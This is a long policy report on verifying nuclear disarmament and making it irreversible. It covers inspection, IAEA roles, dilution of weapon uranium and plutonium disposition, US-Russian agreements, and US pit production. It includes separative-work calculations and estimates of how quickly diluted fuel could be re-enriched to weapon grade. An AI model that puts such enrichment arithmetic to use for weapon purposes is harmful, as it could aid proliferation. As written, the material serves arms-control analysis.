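The Partnership's 2018 table-top exercise in London showed how little experience states have with this problem. The organisers borrowed their model from the Conventional Forces in Europe Treaty, a 1990 agreement under which states exchanged data on tanks and other weapons and inspected each other's bases. Marek Sobótka, a Polish officer who co-chaired the working group, wrote in NTI's *IPNDV Experts Tackle 14 Steps of Disarmament Lifecycle, Test Theories and Methods* that two questions remained open: how to check warheads inside containers, and how to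 choose the sites for challenge inspections, which take place at locations a state has not declared.

The second question is harder because inspectors who choose sites at random are unlikely to find a small store in a large country. Intelligence from another government would improve their odds, but the accused state may say that its rival is using the inspectors to spy. Muti, Christopher and Stott (2023), in *The Role of Verification in Supporting Irreversible Nuclear Disarmament*, note that international bodies often face obstacles to using national technical means, the satellites and other sources that states operate for themselves. In Oslo, the Partnership's members discussed using these sources more widely.

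### Declarations and production records

Muti and colleagues at VERTIC want states to declare their weapons, material and plants before dismantling begins. Inspectors could then compare the declaration with what they saw over many years of reductions. They would also learn how a country's plants and paperwork normally worked, which would help them tell an old bookkeeping error from a sign of concealment. An early declaration also makes lying harder, because a state that left 50 warheads off its first list would have to keep every later record consistent with the false figure.

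The new UN expert group has a narrower mandate on this point. It includes checking whether a state's declaration of nuclear material is correct and complete, but only once the state says it has no nuclear weapons left. By then, the warheads and some of the plants that could have helped inspectors check the declaration might be gone. The mandate also covers nuclear declarations in general, so the group could still recommend starting these checks earlier.

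Inspectors can use production records to estimate how much material is missing. If they know how long a reactor ran and at what power, they can calculate roughly how much plutonium it made. They then subtract what the state used in tests, lost as waste and still has in storage, and any large remainder needs an explanation.

The difficulty is that the error grows with the size of the programme. If a country made 50 tonnes of plutonium and inspectors could reconstruct the total to within 1%, the uncertainty would be 500 kilograms, enough for 125 warheads at an assumed 4 kilograms each. If another country made only 500 kilograms, the same 1% would be 5 kilograms, or about one warhead. South Africa, whose records the IAEA checked after the country had disarmed, had a small programme. The same method would be far less reassuring in Russia or the United States, even if both cooperated fully.

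Leonardo Bandarra, Noah Mayhew and Malte Göttsche reach a similar conclusion in an article summarised in VCDNP's *The IAEA and Irreversibility* (2024). They think governments will need realistic expectations about completeness because former nuclear-armed states will have large stocks. They want the IAEA and its members to start working out what counts as "sufficient confidence" that nobody is reversing disarmament, and to weigh that confidence against the cost of inspection.

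Parties to the prohibition treaty have considered a simpler approach. In January 2025 the co-chairs of their working group on verification argued that inspectors could confirm irreversible disarmament without access to weapon secrets. As Hiroshima Prefecture describes the report, inspectors would concentrate on fissile material and the plants that produce it, and the disarming state would take policy steps to show its commitment. This would avoid much of the trouble with closed containers and fake warheads, because it would matter less whether a particular object had been a real warhead. But it would depend heavily on complete accounts of fissile material, which are most uncertain for the largest arsenals.

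### What makes inspection help disarmament last

If inspectors can never be certain of completeness, they also need to watch for attempts to rebuild the programme. Muti and colleagues identify several features that would make this monitoring more useful.

The first is that every party has to trust the system. A government without that trust will want to keep some ability to rebuild as insurance and will resist demolishing its plants. Its disarmament will then be easier to reverse, which gives its rivals a reason to keep plants of their own. Better inspection could break this cycle by making governments more willing to accept drastic measures. Trust depends partly on whether the parties understand what the inspectors can and cannot detect. Even so, Muti and colleagues expect states to draw their own conclusions about an alleged violation when their security is at risk.

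Early detection would lengthen the warning time and could also discourage cheating, because a state caught months or years before it has a nuclear weapon gives others a reason to act against it while it cannot yet deter them with one.

Muti and colleagues also want measures designed to catch evasion. Before 1991, IAEA inspectors concentrated on the sites that states had declared and missed Iraq's secret weapons programme. The agency responded with the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives it more information and access to more places. A state that fears such inspections may have to build secret plants and buy equipment illegally, which takes longer and creates more chances of discovery. The most effective of these measures are also highly intrusive, so negotiators would probably weaken some of them.

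Several modest steps can work well together. If a state has sealed its uranium in a store, dismantled its centrifuges and removed the workshops that shape uranium metal, it would have to undo several steps to rearm, which gives inspectors several chances to notice. Muti and colleagues would focus long-term inspections on whatever a state had kept. If it gave up plutonium but went on enriching uranium for power stations, the enrichment plants would deserve most of the attention.

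Weapon scientists have much of the expertise that inspectors need, and many verification methods come from the laboratories that design warheads. Closing those laboratories would make rearmament harder, as Ritchie argues, but could also leave inspection teams without people who know what to look for. Muti and colleagues regard separating verification expertise from weapon expertise as a significant and probably unavoidable challenge. An international body could employ some of the former designers, but they would still have their weapon skills.

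### Who should inspect

The IAEA is the obvious candidate because it already inspects nuclear material around the world. Bandarra, Mayhew and Göttsche give it a central role in checking that states do not reverse their reductions, most likely after disarmament, when the work would be close to what its inspectors do now. Mark Hibbs, an analyst at the Carnegie Endowment, reasons similarly in Arms Control Wonk's *IAEA Safeguards and Nuclear Disarmament Verification* (2024). He argues that the earlier the agency became involved, the more often its staff would encounter warheads, material in secret shapes and sites full of weapon information.

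Hibbs suggests that states might set up a separate body for the early stages, to account for the weapons and remove or mask any secret characteristics of the material before the IAEA took over. This could give nuclear-weapon states a larger part in the sensitive work without changing the agency's role elsewhere. The handover would be a weak point, however, because if the IAEA had not seen the earlier stages, it would have to rely on another organisation's word that the material came from warheads.

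Relying on the IAEA alone raises more basic objections. Its safeguards cover nuclear material, but a state preparing to rearm might also test explosives, design warheads or build an assembly plant. The agency would need authority to inspect these activities and staff who understood them. Bandarra and colleagues expect that the culture of its secretariat would need to change, and they worry that arguments over a new mandate could politicise its existing work.

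The IAEA's legal powers also depend on the state's continuing consent. If a country leaves the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the agency loses its authority to inspect it under that treaty. Some nuclear-weapon states have withdrawn material from voluntary safeguards, as South Africa complained in 2025. Countries can now choose how much inspection to accept when they decide whether to adopt the Additional Protocol, but Hibbs would not give disarming states that choice. He also expects non-nuclear-weapon states to object if former nuclear powers get easier terms than they do.

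A new organisation could have broader powers and specialised staff from the start, but the states negotiating its founding treaty would have to settle the same disputes about access and consent. States that want international oversight disagree about which institution should provide it. In 2025 the Non-Aligned Movement proposed that the IAEA verify the irreversible removal of weapon material and that a standing committee monitor the nuclear-weapon states' disarmament steps. China prefers to leave specific measures to the parties to each agreement. Dividing the work seems most practical. Specialists permitted to handle weapon secrets would begin it, and the IAEA would take responsibility for material once it no longer reveals any secrets.

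### What inspection would cost

Mayhew and colleagues observe that the measures that make disarmament hardest to reverse also tend to need the most intrusive and expensive verification. One reason is the number of places to inspect. In 1992 a Russian deputy minister told Hibbs that the Soviet Union had kept nuclear materials and other weapon-related items at "hundreds of different places across 10 time zones".

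Ipindovia would need 7,000 working days, or about 28 years, to dismantle its 500 warheads one at a time at the 2017 exercise's assumed pace of 14 working days each. To finish in five years, its technicians would need to work on about six at once, each under inspection. The United States dismantled 354 warheads in 2017, according to official figures that Hiroshima Prefecture reproduces. At 14 days each, that would mean about 20 in progress at any time. American dismantlement had slowed to 69 warheads in 2023, with about 2,000 waiting, even without the added work of foreign inspections. A real plant might become faster with practice, so these figures are only a rough guide to the staff required.

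The largest continuing expense might come from civil nuclear power. Hibbs expects developing countries to insist that former nuclear-weapon states accept safeguards on all their nuclear activities, as all other states do. This could bring some 300 more power reactors under routine IAEA inspection, more than doubling the present number. The IAEA would have to pay for these inspections even if another organisation had verified the dismantlement of every warhead.

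States could reduce the long-term cost of verification by demolishing more facilities at the beginning. Inspectors must return to a working enrichment plant for as long as it operates, but a demolished one needs only an occasional check that nobody is rebuilding it.

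## Whether weapon material can be put beyond reuse

The last of the International Partnership's 14 steps is the disposition of material from dismantled warheads. How much this slows a return to nuclear weapons depends on the material. A state that dilutes highly enriched uranium with another uranium isotope must enrich it again before using it in a weapon. A state can also mix plutonium with uranium, but it can later separate the two chemically because they are different elements.

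### What dilution does to uranium

Weapon uranium is about 90% uranium-235, and the rest is mostly uranium-238. The two isotopes behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so enrichment plants have to separate them by their slight difference in mass, usually in centrifuges. Blending weapon uranium with natural uranium until uranium-235 makes up 4.4% of the mixture produces ordinary reactor fuel, which is useless in a bomb.

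But dilution doesn't destroy any uranium-235. One kilogram of weapon uranium makes about 24 kilograms of this fuel, and an enrichment plant could turn the fuel back into slightly more than a kilogram of weapon uranium, because the natural uranium used to dilute it adds some uranium-235.

Engineers measure the effort of enrichment in separative work units. A plant takes in *F* kilograms of feed and produces *P* kilograms of enriched uranium and *T* kilograms of waste, called tails. If *x* is the fraction of uranium-235 in each, the amounts are:

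*F* = *P* (*x*ₚ − *x*ₜ) ÷ (*x*_f − *x*ₜ)

*T* = *F* − *P*

The work is the value of what comes out minus the value of what went in:

*W* = *P* × V(*x*ₚ) + *T* × V(*x*ₜ) − *F* × V(*x*_f)

V(*x*) = (2*x* − 1) ln(*x* ÷ (1 − *x*))

The value function V is zero for an even mixture of the two isotopes and rises as the mixture gets purer in either direction.

Suppose a plant makes one kilogram of 90% uranium from 4.4% fuel and leaves 0.3% uranium-235 in the tails. It needs 0.897 ÷ 0.041 = 21.9 kilograms of fuel and produces 20.9 kilograms of tails. The work is then:

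*W* = 1.76 + (20.9 × 5.77) − (21.9 × 2.81) ≈ 61 units

The same calculation for other starting materials gives these results:

| Starting material | Amount needed for 1 kg of 90% uranium | Separative work still to do | Share of the work already done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium (0.711%) | 218 kg | 193 units | None |
| Reactor fuel (4.4%) | 22 kg | 61 units | 68% |
| Uranium at 20% | 4.6 kg | 18 units | 90% |

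Weapon uranium diluted to reactor fuel retains about two thirds of the work that went into enriching it. If a state stops diluting just below 20% enrichment, the uranium counts as low-enriched but retains about nine tenths of that work.

How much the remaining third matters depends on whether the state has an enrichment plant. Suppose a bomb takes 25 kilograms of 90% uranium and a plant can do 120,000 units of enrichment work a year, roughly enough to fuel one large power reactor. Once its operators had rearranged the centrifuges, the plant could make a bomb's worth from natural uranium in about 15 days, or from the diluted fuel in about five. A state with no plant would have to build one first, which would take far longer.

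A state can enrich the fuel again while it is stored at home. Once the state exports the fuel or burns it in a reactor, it has to start again from natural uranium and do all 193 units of enrichment work for each kilogram.

### Five hundred tonnes of Russian uranium

The United States and Russia tried dilution on a large scale. Under a 1993 agreement, Russia would dilute 500 tonnes of weapon uranium and sell the resulting fuel to the United States for use in power stations. Matthew Bunn's 2007 article for the Arms Control Association, *Troubled Disposition*, gives the original price as about $12 billion.

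Mayhew and colleagues report that monitors could observe containers holding uranium parts from dismantled weapons and take agreed measurements. The two countries also specified equipment that could confirm the conversion without revealing secrets.

Inspecting only the fuel that arrived in America could not have shown that it came from weapon uranium. Russia had a large enrichment industry and could have made identical fuel from natural uranium while keeping its weapon uranium, so inspectors also had to check the material going into the dilution process. As in the Trilateral Initiative, which warhead a part had come from mattered little, because any weapon uranium that Russia diluted and exported was gone from its stockpile.

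The arrangement had a difficult start, which a panel of American scientists cited in 2000 as a sign that what is easier in principle "may still not be easy enough in practice". But Russia finished diluting the 500 tonnes in 2013, and the last of the fuel reached the United States that December. The uranium would have been enough for 20,000 bombs at 25 kilograms each. For much of the agreement, the fuel generated about a tenth of American electricity.

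The 1993 agreement under which Russia sold the United States reactor fuel made from weapons uranium is probably the most successful case of irreversible disposition so far. Power stations have used the fuel, so Russia could not get it back by leaving the agreement. Both countries also had a commercial reason to continue, since Russia earned money and American power companies wanted the fuel. The agreement disposed of surplus material, but it did not greatly limit Russia's ability to make weapons, because Russia kept its enrichment plants and a large stock of highly enriched uranium.

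### Three ways to dispose of plutonium

Plutonium has no isotope that a state could practically add to make it useless in weapons. The National Academy of Sciences found that plutonium fuel cost more than low-enriched uranium fuel for existing power reactors, even if the plutonium itself was free, because plutonium is toxic and has to be guarded against theft. Governments would therefore have to pay to dispose of plutonium, while disposing of uranium could make a profit.

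Dilution alone won't work, so the aim is to make plutonium difficult to handle and extract. In the early 1990s, a National Academy committee considered exotic options, including launching the plutonium into space and dissolving it in the oceans. It recommended using the plutonium as reactor fuel or immobilising it with radioactive waste, which seemed less problematic. The United States later chose dilution and burial, which was cheaper.

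| Method | What happens to the plutonium | What reuse would take |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor fuel | A factory mixes it with uranium to make mixed-oxide fuel; a reactor consumes part of it and makes the rest highly radioactive | Reprocessing the spent fuel; the plutonium is no longer weapons-grade |
| Immobilisation | Technicians put it in ceramic or glass, inside a large canister of highly radioactive glass | Opening the canister and extracting the plutonium, which is still weapons-grade |
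| Dilution and burial | Technicians mix it with other material and bury the drums in a salt formation in New Mexico | Digging up the drums and extracting the plutonium, which is still weapons-grade and has no strong radiation around it |

Each method leaves some plutonium that a state with a reprocessing plant could recover. Using the plutonium as reactor fuel raises the share of plutonium-240, which makes the material less attractive to weapon designers, but the National Academy committee concluded that a state could still make nuclear weapons from it.

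All three methods also require taking plutonium out of secure storage, processing it and transporting it. Bunn warned that this could increase the risk of theft unless security was very strict. He supported an earlier recommendation that states protect separated plutonium as carefully as nuclear weapons.

### The spent fuel standard

In 1994 the committee published the spent fuel standard, under which weapon plutonium should be about as hard to obtain, process and use in weapons as the plutonium in ordinary spent fuel from power reactors. The National Academy of Sciences' *Spent-Fuel Standard for Disposition of Excess Weapon Plutonium*, the panel's report from 2000, explains the reasoning. Civil spent fuel was expected to contain more than 1,000 tonnes of plutonium over the next few decades. Making a few dozen tonnes of weapon plutonium much harder to recover than that would take money and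 time without greatly reducing the overall danger, so the standard set an upper limit on difficulty as well as a minimum.

Only the material's own properties count towards it, such as its weight, its radioactivity and the difficulty of extracting the plutonium. The panel pointed out that if locks, alarms and guards also counted, even intact pits would pass in a strong enough vault.

Spent fuel becomes easier to handle as its radioactivity fades, so the committee based the standard on fuel that had been out of a reactor for 20 to 30 years. It also allowed a strength in one respect to offset a weakness in another. A proposed 2,200-kilogram glass log would hold about as much plutonium as a 660-kilogram fuel assembly. The log would emit about a third as much radiation and contain plutonium better suited to weapons, but it would be more than three times as heavy. The committee judged that both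 the log and the assembly met the standard.

The panel then considered who might try to recover the plutonium. A heavy and highly radioactive object is a serious obstacle for thieves, who would need lifting equipment, shielding and somewhere to process it without being caught. The state that owns it already has all of these. The panel rated radiation and the difficulty of chemical separation as obstacles of low importance to such a state, and thought the weight of each object would hardly matter. The chance of detection mattered more, but only if the state wanted to work in secret.

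This limits how much the standard can contribute to irreversible disarmament. Plutonium that meets it is well protected from terrorists, but a former nuclear power with a reprocessing plant could recover it fairly easily. The panel still thought the standard useful for disarmament, because changing the material's form is a much stronger sign that a state intends its reductions to last than guarding it. Recovering the plutonium would also take more work than removing it from a vault, which could give other states some extra warning time.

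### The plutonium agreement

In 2000 the United States and Russia each agreed to dispose of 34 tonnes of weapon plutonium. The combined 68 tonnes would be enough for about 17,000 warheads at four kilograms each. Russia planned to use all of its share as reactor fuel, while the United States planned to use about three quarters of its share as fuel and immobilise the rest.

The two countries wanted different things from the agreement. According to Bunn, most American officials saw little danger in their own surplus plutonium and were disposing of it mainly to get Russia to do the same. The Russian government didn't consider its surplus a major security problem either. It saw plutonium as a future source of energy, and thought that anyone who wanted Russia to use it before it made economic sense should pay the extra cost.

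By 2007 the estimated cost of the Russian programme had risen from $1.8 billion to $4.1 billion, and foreign governments had pledged only about $850 million. The American estimate had more than doubled to over $10 billion. Both countries had expected to open fuel factories in 2007, but the schedules had slipped to 2016 for the American one and 2018 for the Russian one. An argument over liability for accidents had also caused years of delay. The Bush administration wanted Russia to accept liability even for damage that American staff caused deliberately, and largely dropped the demand in 2006.

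Russian negotiators had objected to immobilisation from the beginning. They called it another form of storage, since the United States could later recover weapons-grade plutonium from the canisters, though at great expense. Russia's own plutonium would go through a reactor, which would change its mix of isotopes.

The National Academy committee did not consider this difference decisive, because plutonium from spent fuel can also be used in weapons. That is a good answer if the main worry is a terrorist bomb, but Russia had a stronger case if the worry was that the United States might rebuild its arsenal. The later panel expected a state in that position to want high-performance weapons, and American designers would presumably prefer the weapons-grade plutonium used in their existing designs.

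The disagreement became much more serious when the United States gave up on turning its plutonium into reactor fuel. It had been building a factory for this at Savannah River in South Carolina, designed to process 3.5 tonnes of plutonium a year, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. As costs kept rising, the Obama administration decided to dilute and bury the plutonium instead. The agreement required Russia's consent to a new method, but the United States went ahead without it. Russia wanted both countries to use the plutonium as fuel. President Putin rejected the burial plan and suspended the agreement in October 2016, the energy news service S&P Global reports.

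Putin's decree also cited unfriendly American actions, and relations had been poor since Russia seized Crimea in 2014. A law he signed later that month set conditions for resuming the agreement, according to RFE/RL's *Putin Signs Law Suspending U.S.-Russian Plutonium Agreement*. The change of method was therefore probably not the only reason for the suspension, but the change gave Russia a legitimate complaint. Burial was open to the same objection as immobilisation and lacked the protection of highly radioactive glass.

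Russia's plan also had weaknesses. The agreement barred Russia from reprocessing the spent fuel only until it had disposed of all 34 tonnes of plutonium. Russia also wanted to use fast reactors, some of which can make more plutonium than they consume. Bunn noted that the original design of Russia's BN-800 reactor would have produced more weapons-grade plutonium than it used, although Russian officials were willing to change it. Spent fuel from a fast reactor could be less radioactive and contain more concentrated plutonium than spent fuel from an ordinary power reactor. Neither country's method would have permanently prevented it from recovering the plutonium.

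Putin signed a law on 27 October 2025 formally ending Russia's participation in the Plutonium Management and Disposition Agreement with the United States. The International Panel on Fissile Materials, a group of independent experts, says in *Russia withdraws from the Plutonium Management and Disposition Agreement* (2025) that the agreement had never entered into force. Dmitry Medvedev, then Russia's president, signed a law ratifying it in 2011, but the government never officially published that law. The University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *Russia formally withdraws from the Protocol for the elimination of military plutonium* says the agreement was in force from July 2011. Either way, neither country had disposed of its 34 tonnes when Russia withdrew.

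Russia's promise not to use the plutonium covered by the agreement for weapons or any other military purpose probably still applies. Putin made the promise in his 2016 decree, and IPFM points out that the 2025 law did not revoke it. He could cancel it with another decree, and nobody outside Russia is checking that the government keeps it. Russia's large supply of other plutonium is a better reason to expect it not to use this material.

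### What the 34 tonnes left behind

Even if both countries had carried out the agreement in full, they would still have had enough plutonium for very large arsenals. Bunn's Arms Control Association article gives the figures as they stood in 2007:

| | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium already separated from spent fuel | 92 tonnes | About 145 tonnes of weapons-grade and 40 tonnes of civil plutonium |
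| Declared surplus | 45 tonnes | Up to 50 tonnes |
| Covered by the agreement | 34 tonnes | 34 tonnes |
| What would remain for weapons | 47 tonnes kept in reserve, enough for about 10,000 warheads | Enough for tens of thousands of warheads |

The estimate of Russia's weapons-grade plutonium was uncertain by about 25 tonnes, enough for more than 6,000 warheads at four kilograms each. Even if other governments had watched Russia dispose of all 34 tonnes, their estimate of how many warheads it could still build would have been uncertain by thousands.

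Bunn thought disposition could make reductions harder to reverse only if it covered most of the plutonium in both countries. If each reduced its arsenal to 1,000 warheads, it would need four or five tonnes of military plutonium and could dispose of the rest. He worried that politicians would deal with the 34 tonnes and wrongly believe they had solved the problem. He wanted governments to build the plants without waiting for a promise to dispose of more, but to design them to handle more plutonium later.

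He also suggested a faster route, in which European power stations would use American or Russian weapon plutonium instead of the roughly ten tonnes of civil plutonium they were already using each year. The civil plutonium would build up in storage, but it would be under international safeguards and less suitable for weapons. At that rate, Europe could have used the 68 tonnes in about seven years without anyone building a new factory. Russia and the United States would have needed Europe's agreement, and would have had to transport the plutonium securely over long distances.

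### From burial back to fuel

The United States sent its first diluted plutonium under the new programme to New Mexico in 2022. Critics doubted that burial there would be enough. Tracy's *Sociotechnical risks posed by the geologic disposal of weapons plutonium* questions whether a repository designed for waste from weapons production could protect surplus plutonium from the environment and from people trying to extract it. Burial makes recovery slower and more visible, because a government would have to reopen the site and bring up thousands of drums. But the diluted plutonium lacks the radiation of spent fuel, so its protection would depend heavily on the repository, which the spent fuel standard does not count as a barrier.

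On 23 May 2025, President Trump ordered the Department of Energy to stop diluting and burying surplus plutonium, except where it had legal obligations to South Carolina, and to offer the material to companies as reactor fuel. The department's *FY 2026 Congressional Justification* (2025) made funding for disposition depend on further study of how much of the plutonium in South Carolina could be used by industry. The United States thus returned to something like Russia's preferred method five months before Russia formally left the agreement.

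In October 2025 the US Department of Energy offered companies 19.7 tonnes of plutonium. The South Carolina Environmental Law Project, a campaign group, described all of it as weapons-grade in *Public Interest Groups Warn National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) on Plutonium Giveaway* (2026). IPFM's *US Department of Energy makes plutonium available to industry* (2025) puts the weapons-grade share at about 7.1 tonnes, a more reliable figure because it comes from a breakdown of the material on offer. IPFM adds that the department has not ruled out returning some of the plutonium to dilution and burial.

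The Department of Energy (2026) reported in June that it had been negotiating with five companies since 27 May: Exodys Energy, Flibe Energy, Oklo, SHINE Technologies and Standard Nuclear. The companies would pay for their own processing plants, and the department promised binding safeguards, continuous monitoring and independent oversight. According to *U.S. Seeks to Give Weapons-Grade Plutonium to Start-Ups for Fuel* (Plumer, 2026), if the talks succeed, this will be the first time the US government has made weapons-grade plutonium available to private companies. In September the South Carolina group sent the department a legal letter demanding a public environmental review of the plan.

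In *Pitting Nuclear Modernization Against Powering AI*, a commentary for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Heather Williams reports that Democrats in Congress warned the plan could help other countries acquire reprocessing technology. They also warned that processing the plutonium might cost $49 billion, compared with $20 billion for burying it. Senator Ed Markey, who has long opposed modernising the arsenal, complained that the government would be giving away plutonium it could use to maintain its weapons.

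Markey's complaint shows that declaring plutonium "surplus" offers limited protection while the material remains usable. Williams suggests that the United States may already have used some of its declared surplus to extend the lives of existing warheads, though she presents this as an assumption. Demand for fuel could also speed up dismantlement, and she cites a press report that senior officials wanted to take warheads apart faster to free more plutonium for industry. A large fuel programme might also compete with warhead production for workers and laboratories, since the same ones handle plutonium for weapons.

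Irreversibility depends mainly on what the companies do after using the fuel. If they use it once and send the spent fuel for disposal, the plutonium could end up close to the spent fuel standard. If they repeatedly separate and reuse the plutonium, the country will have working reprocessing plants and a supply of separated plutonium. The department wants the programme to encourage recycling, so the second outcome is a real possibility. The material might then be legally farther from the weapons programme but still fairly easy to use in weapons.

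### The "practically irrecoverable" test

The IAEA has a stricter test for when inspectors can stop watching nuclear material. Under its standard agreement with non-nuclear-weapon states, safeguards can end when the material has been consumed, has been diluted so much that it has no relevant nuclear use, or has become "practicably irrecoverable" (now usually written "practically irrecoverable"). Fattah and Khlebnikov quote the rule in full in *A Proposal for Technical Criteria for Termination of Safeguards*.

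Diluting weapon uranium into reactor fuel does not meet this test, because the fuel still has an obvious nuclear use. The spent fuel standard, the best-known standard for plutonium disposition, does not meet it either. The IAEA keeps spent fuel under safeguards and plans to continue after states bury it, because somebody could dig it up and extract the plutonium. The IAEA would therefore want to inspect a state's plutonium indefinitely even if it met the standard.

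Experts had hoped to turn "irrecoverable" into a measurable limit, but ran into several problems. One was that a limit on concentration does not limit the total amount of plutonium. Suppose the limit were one gram of plutonium per kilogram of waste. A country with ten tonnes of waste at that limit would have ten kilograms of plutonium, enough for two warheads at four kilograms each. A country with 1,000 tonnes of the same waste would also meet the limit, but would have enough plutonium for 250.

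The form of the waste matters too. Plutonium dissolved in a liquid may be easier to recover than the same amount in glass.

It was also hard to define when recovery would be too expensive. A power company would stop recovering plutonium when the process cost more than the fuel was worth, but a government that wanted a weapon might pay hundreds of times as much. Better technology could also make recovery cheaper after inspections had ended.

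The effort did produce some practical rules. In the mid-1990s the IAEA adopted an internal policy, based partly on advice from outside experts, that set concentration limits for certain kinds of waste. Such limits can work for a familiar material in a particular form, though nobody has found a formula that covers every material and form.

The National Academy panel also preferred a systematic comparison followed by expert judgement when it considered replacing the spent fuel standard with a formula. It found that the importance of each obstacle depended on who was trying to recover the plutonium, and that spent fuel varied too much to provide a single benchmark. A precise rule could also delay disposition, leaving the plutonium in a more dangerous form while experts argued about small differences.

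Mayhew and colleagues think disarmament inspectors could follow the IAEA's approach and stop monitoring material that they agree is practically irrecoverable. This would save money, especially in countries with large amounts of waste from weapons production. But the inspectors would need to consider the state's whole stock and the state's ability to process it, as well as the concentration in each drum. They would also need a way to resume inspections if recovery became easier, because otherwise a state could start extracting plutonium from unmonitored material.

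## How long rebuilding would take

Mayhew and colleagues estimated in 2025 that a state that had disposed of all its weapons-usable material would need at least two to five years longer to build a significant number of warheads. They made similar estimates for other disarmament steps. All of these are expert judgements, because no state has ever rebuilt an arsenal after giving it up. The nearest real cases are attempts to restart a factory, remake a lost material or reopen a closed site, which have taken from a few months to several decades.

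### Nine steps and their reversal times

Adam Bernstein, one of the study's three authors, did the technical analysis after a long career at two American weapons laboratories. The three use "rearmament" to mean producing ten or more weapons, unless they specify otherwise. They call this threshold somewhat arbitrary but point out that ten weapons could matter a great deal if nobody else had any. They rated each step by how much it would contribute to irreversibility.

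| Step | Contribution | Estimated effect on rebuilding time |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Take warheads off missiles and aircraft, and disable the delivery systems | Limited | Fairly easy to undo; no figure |
| 2. Monitor stored warheads and pits | Limited | Technically easy to undo, though inspectors would notice; no figure |
| 3. Destroy the pits | Moderate | Years, or months to a year if a pit factory still works |
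| 4. Stop making pits and weapons | Moderate | Adds months or years for 10 to 100 pits, and perhaps as long again for the weapons |
| 5. Destroy or disable the pit factories | Significant | Extends it to several years |
| 6. Dispose of the fissile material | Significant | Adds at least two to five years |
| 7. Destroy or disable military enrichment and reprocessing plants and plutonium production reactors | Significant | Adds about five years, less if the state has a large civil industry |
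| 8. Stop investing in weapon design laboratories | Significant | No figure |
| 9. Destroy all enrichment and reprocessing plants, including civil ones | Significant | Adds five to ten years or longer |

The figures don't all refer to the same number of weapons. The last one is for "a few dozen", so a state that wanted only ten might need less time. Mayhew and colleagues also accept that a state could produce its first few weapons sooner than any of these estimates.

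The time needed depends heavily on several assumptions. Step 4 shrinks to months if the state applies few or no safety standards. The length of step 5 depends on what "destroy or disable" means. When the United States and Russia eliminated missile bases under their treaties, they usually destroyed only the parts needed for the banned activity and abandoned or converted the rest. A state that did the same to its pit factory would still have a building for new machines. Mayhew and colleagues expect their time estimates to stay fairly stable, but warn that 3D printing could make pit production cheaper and harder to detect.

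They argue that several steps together may contribute much more to irreversibility than each would alone. Steps 3 and 5 are an example. If a state demolishes its pit factory but keeps 500 pits, it can build ten warheads without the factory, so the demolition adds no time. If it destroys the pits but keeps a working factory, it needs up to a year to replace them. If it destroys both the pits and the factory, it needs several years.

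Other combinations add less time than the sum of their separate delays, because a state could rebuild facilities such as its pit factory and its enrichment plant at the same time, as in the warning-time calculation earlier. Adding up the whole column would give 20 years or more, which is far too long for an industrial country. According to the VERTIC study, such a country could probably rearm within a decade even after losing all its nuclear facilities.

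### American pit production since 1989

The best-documented attempt to restart part of a weapons complex has taken much longer than these estimates suggest. During the Cold War, workers at the Rocky Flats plant in Colorado made between 1,000 and 2,000 pits a year, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Production stopped in 1989 after the FBI raided the plant over safety and environmental violations. The Energy Department considered reopening it but decided not to. *Nuclear Weapons* (1998), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, found that nine years after the shutdown the department still could not make pits for the stockpile.

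*U.S. Nuclear Weapon “Pit” Production Options for Congress* (Medalia 2014) describes a long series of replacement projects, each differing from the last in site, size or schedule. The table lists the main ones and the current plan.

| Plan | Target | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Small production line at Los Alamos (1996) | About 30 pits for the W88 missile warhead | The first 11 pits fit for the stockpile came in 2007 |
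| Modern Pit Facility (2002) | 125 to 450 pits a year | Congress removed the money in the 2006 budget |
| Complex 2030 (2006) | 125 pits a year by 2022 | Nobody built the new plutonium centre |
| Los Alamos and Savannah River (2018) | 80 pits a year, by 2030 | The Savannah River plant is now due in 2035 |

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that runs the weapons plants, currently plans to make 30 pits a year at Los Alamos and 50 at Savannah River. At Savannah River, it is converting an unfinished factory that was designed to make disarmament harder to reverse by turning surplus plutonium into reactor fuel.

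Defense Daily's *DOE Approves Cost Range for S.C. Nuke Core Factory* put the original cost estimate for the Savannah River plant at $6.9 billion to $11.1 billion. By October 2026 the figure was $23.5 billion for the main building alone, according to ExchangeMonitor's *NNSA sets $23.5 billion baseline for SRPPF main building* (2026).

The Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that advises the Pentagon, concluded that no available option would deliver 80 pits a year by 2030. It looked at the Energy Department's past projects and found none that had succeeded on a comparable schedule and budget. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2023) criticised the NNSA for having neither a complete schedule nor an estimate of the programme's full cost, and the NNSA still had no adequate cost estimate in April 2026.

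Los Alamos has made more progress. It produced the first pit for a new warhead, the W87-1, in October 2024. A law had required the laboratory to make at least ten pits in the 2024 financial year, which ended the month before, followed by 20 in 2025 and 30 in 2026. When The Washington Times (2025) asked whether the laboratory was meeting these targets, an NNSA spokesman said the answer was classified. In April 2026 Energy Secretary Chris Wright told Congress that the laboratory had "just begun" production and that he wanted 100 pits in total during the current administration (Salem, 2026, in *EnergySec*). A month earlier, the laboratory's director had said it was ahead of schedule to reach 30 a year by 2028. *NNSA Charts Buildup as Delays Mount* (Liang, 2026) describes an internal memo from February that sets a target of 60 a year by the end of 2028.

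After Rocky Flats stopped making plutonium pits, the United States took 18 years to make 11 that met its own standards. If it succeeds in reaching 80 a year, it will have taken more than 40 years to do so. This looks like strong evidence that rebuilding is slow.

But those 11 pits would have been enough to pass the Vienna Center's ten-weapon threshold. Medalia also reports that after 2007 Los Alamos could have made about ten pits a year, but the Pentagon had no need for them. So for much of the time that the United States lacked a real pit factory, it could probably have made the pits for ten warheads in about a year. At 30 pits a year, it would take four months. Whether the country has lacked the ability to make pits for decades or regained it in 2007 depends on how many pits it must be able to make.

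### Fogbank

Fogbank is the code name of a secret material in the W76, a US submarine warhead. The Y-12 plant in Tennessee stopped making Fogbank in 1989. About a decade later, the government decided to refurbish the W76 and needed more Fogbank. The GAO reported in 2009 that the NNSA had kept few records of the process and that almost all the staff who knew it had retired or left.

Y-12 had to build a new facility and work out the process again. Its first product failed to meet the requirements, even though engineers thought they were following the original method. According to a 2009 account in *Nuclear Weapons Journal*, a Los Alamos magazine, they eventually found that the old raw material had contained an impurity the finished product depended on, which modern purification removed. The original workers didn't know the impurity mattered, so even complete records would not have mentioned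 it.

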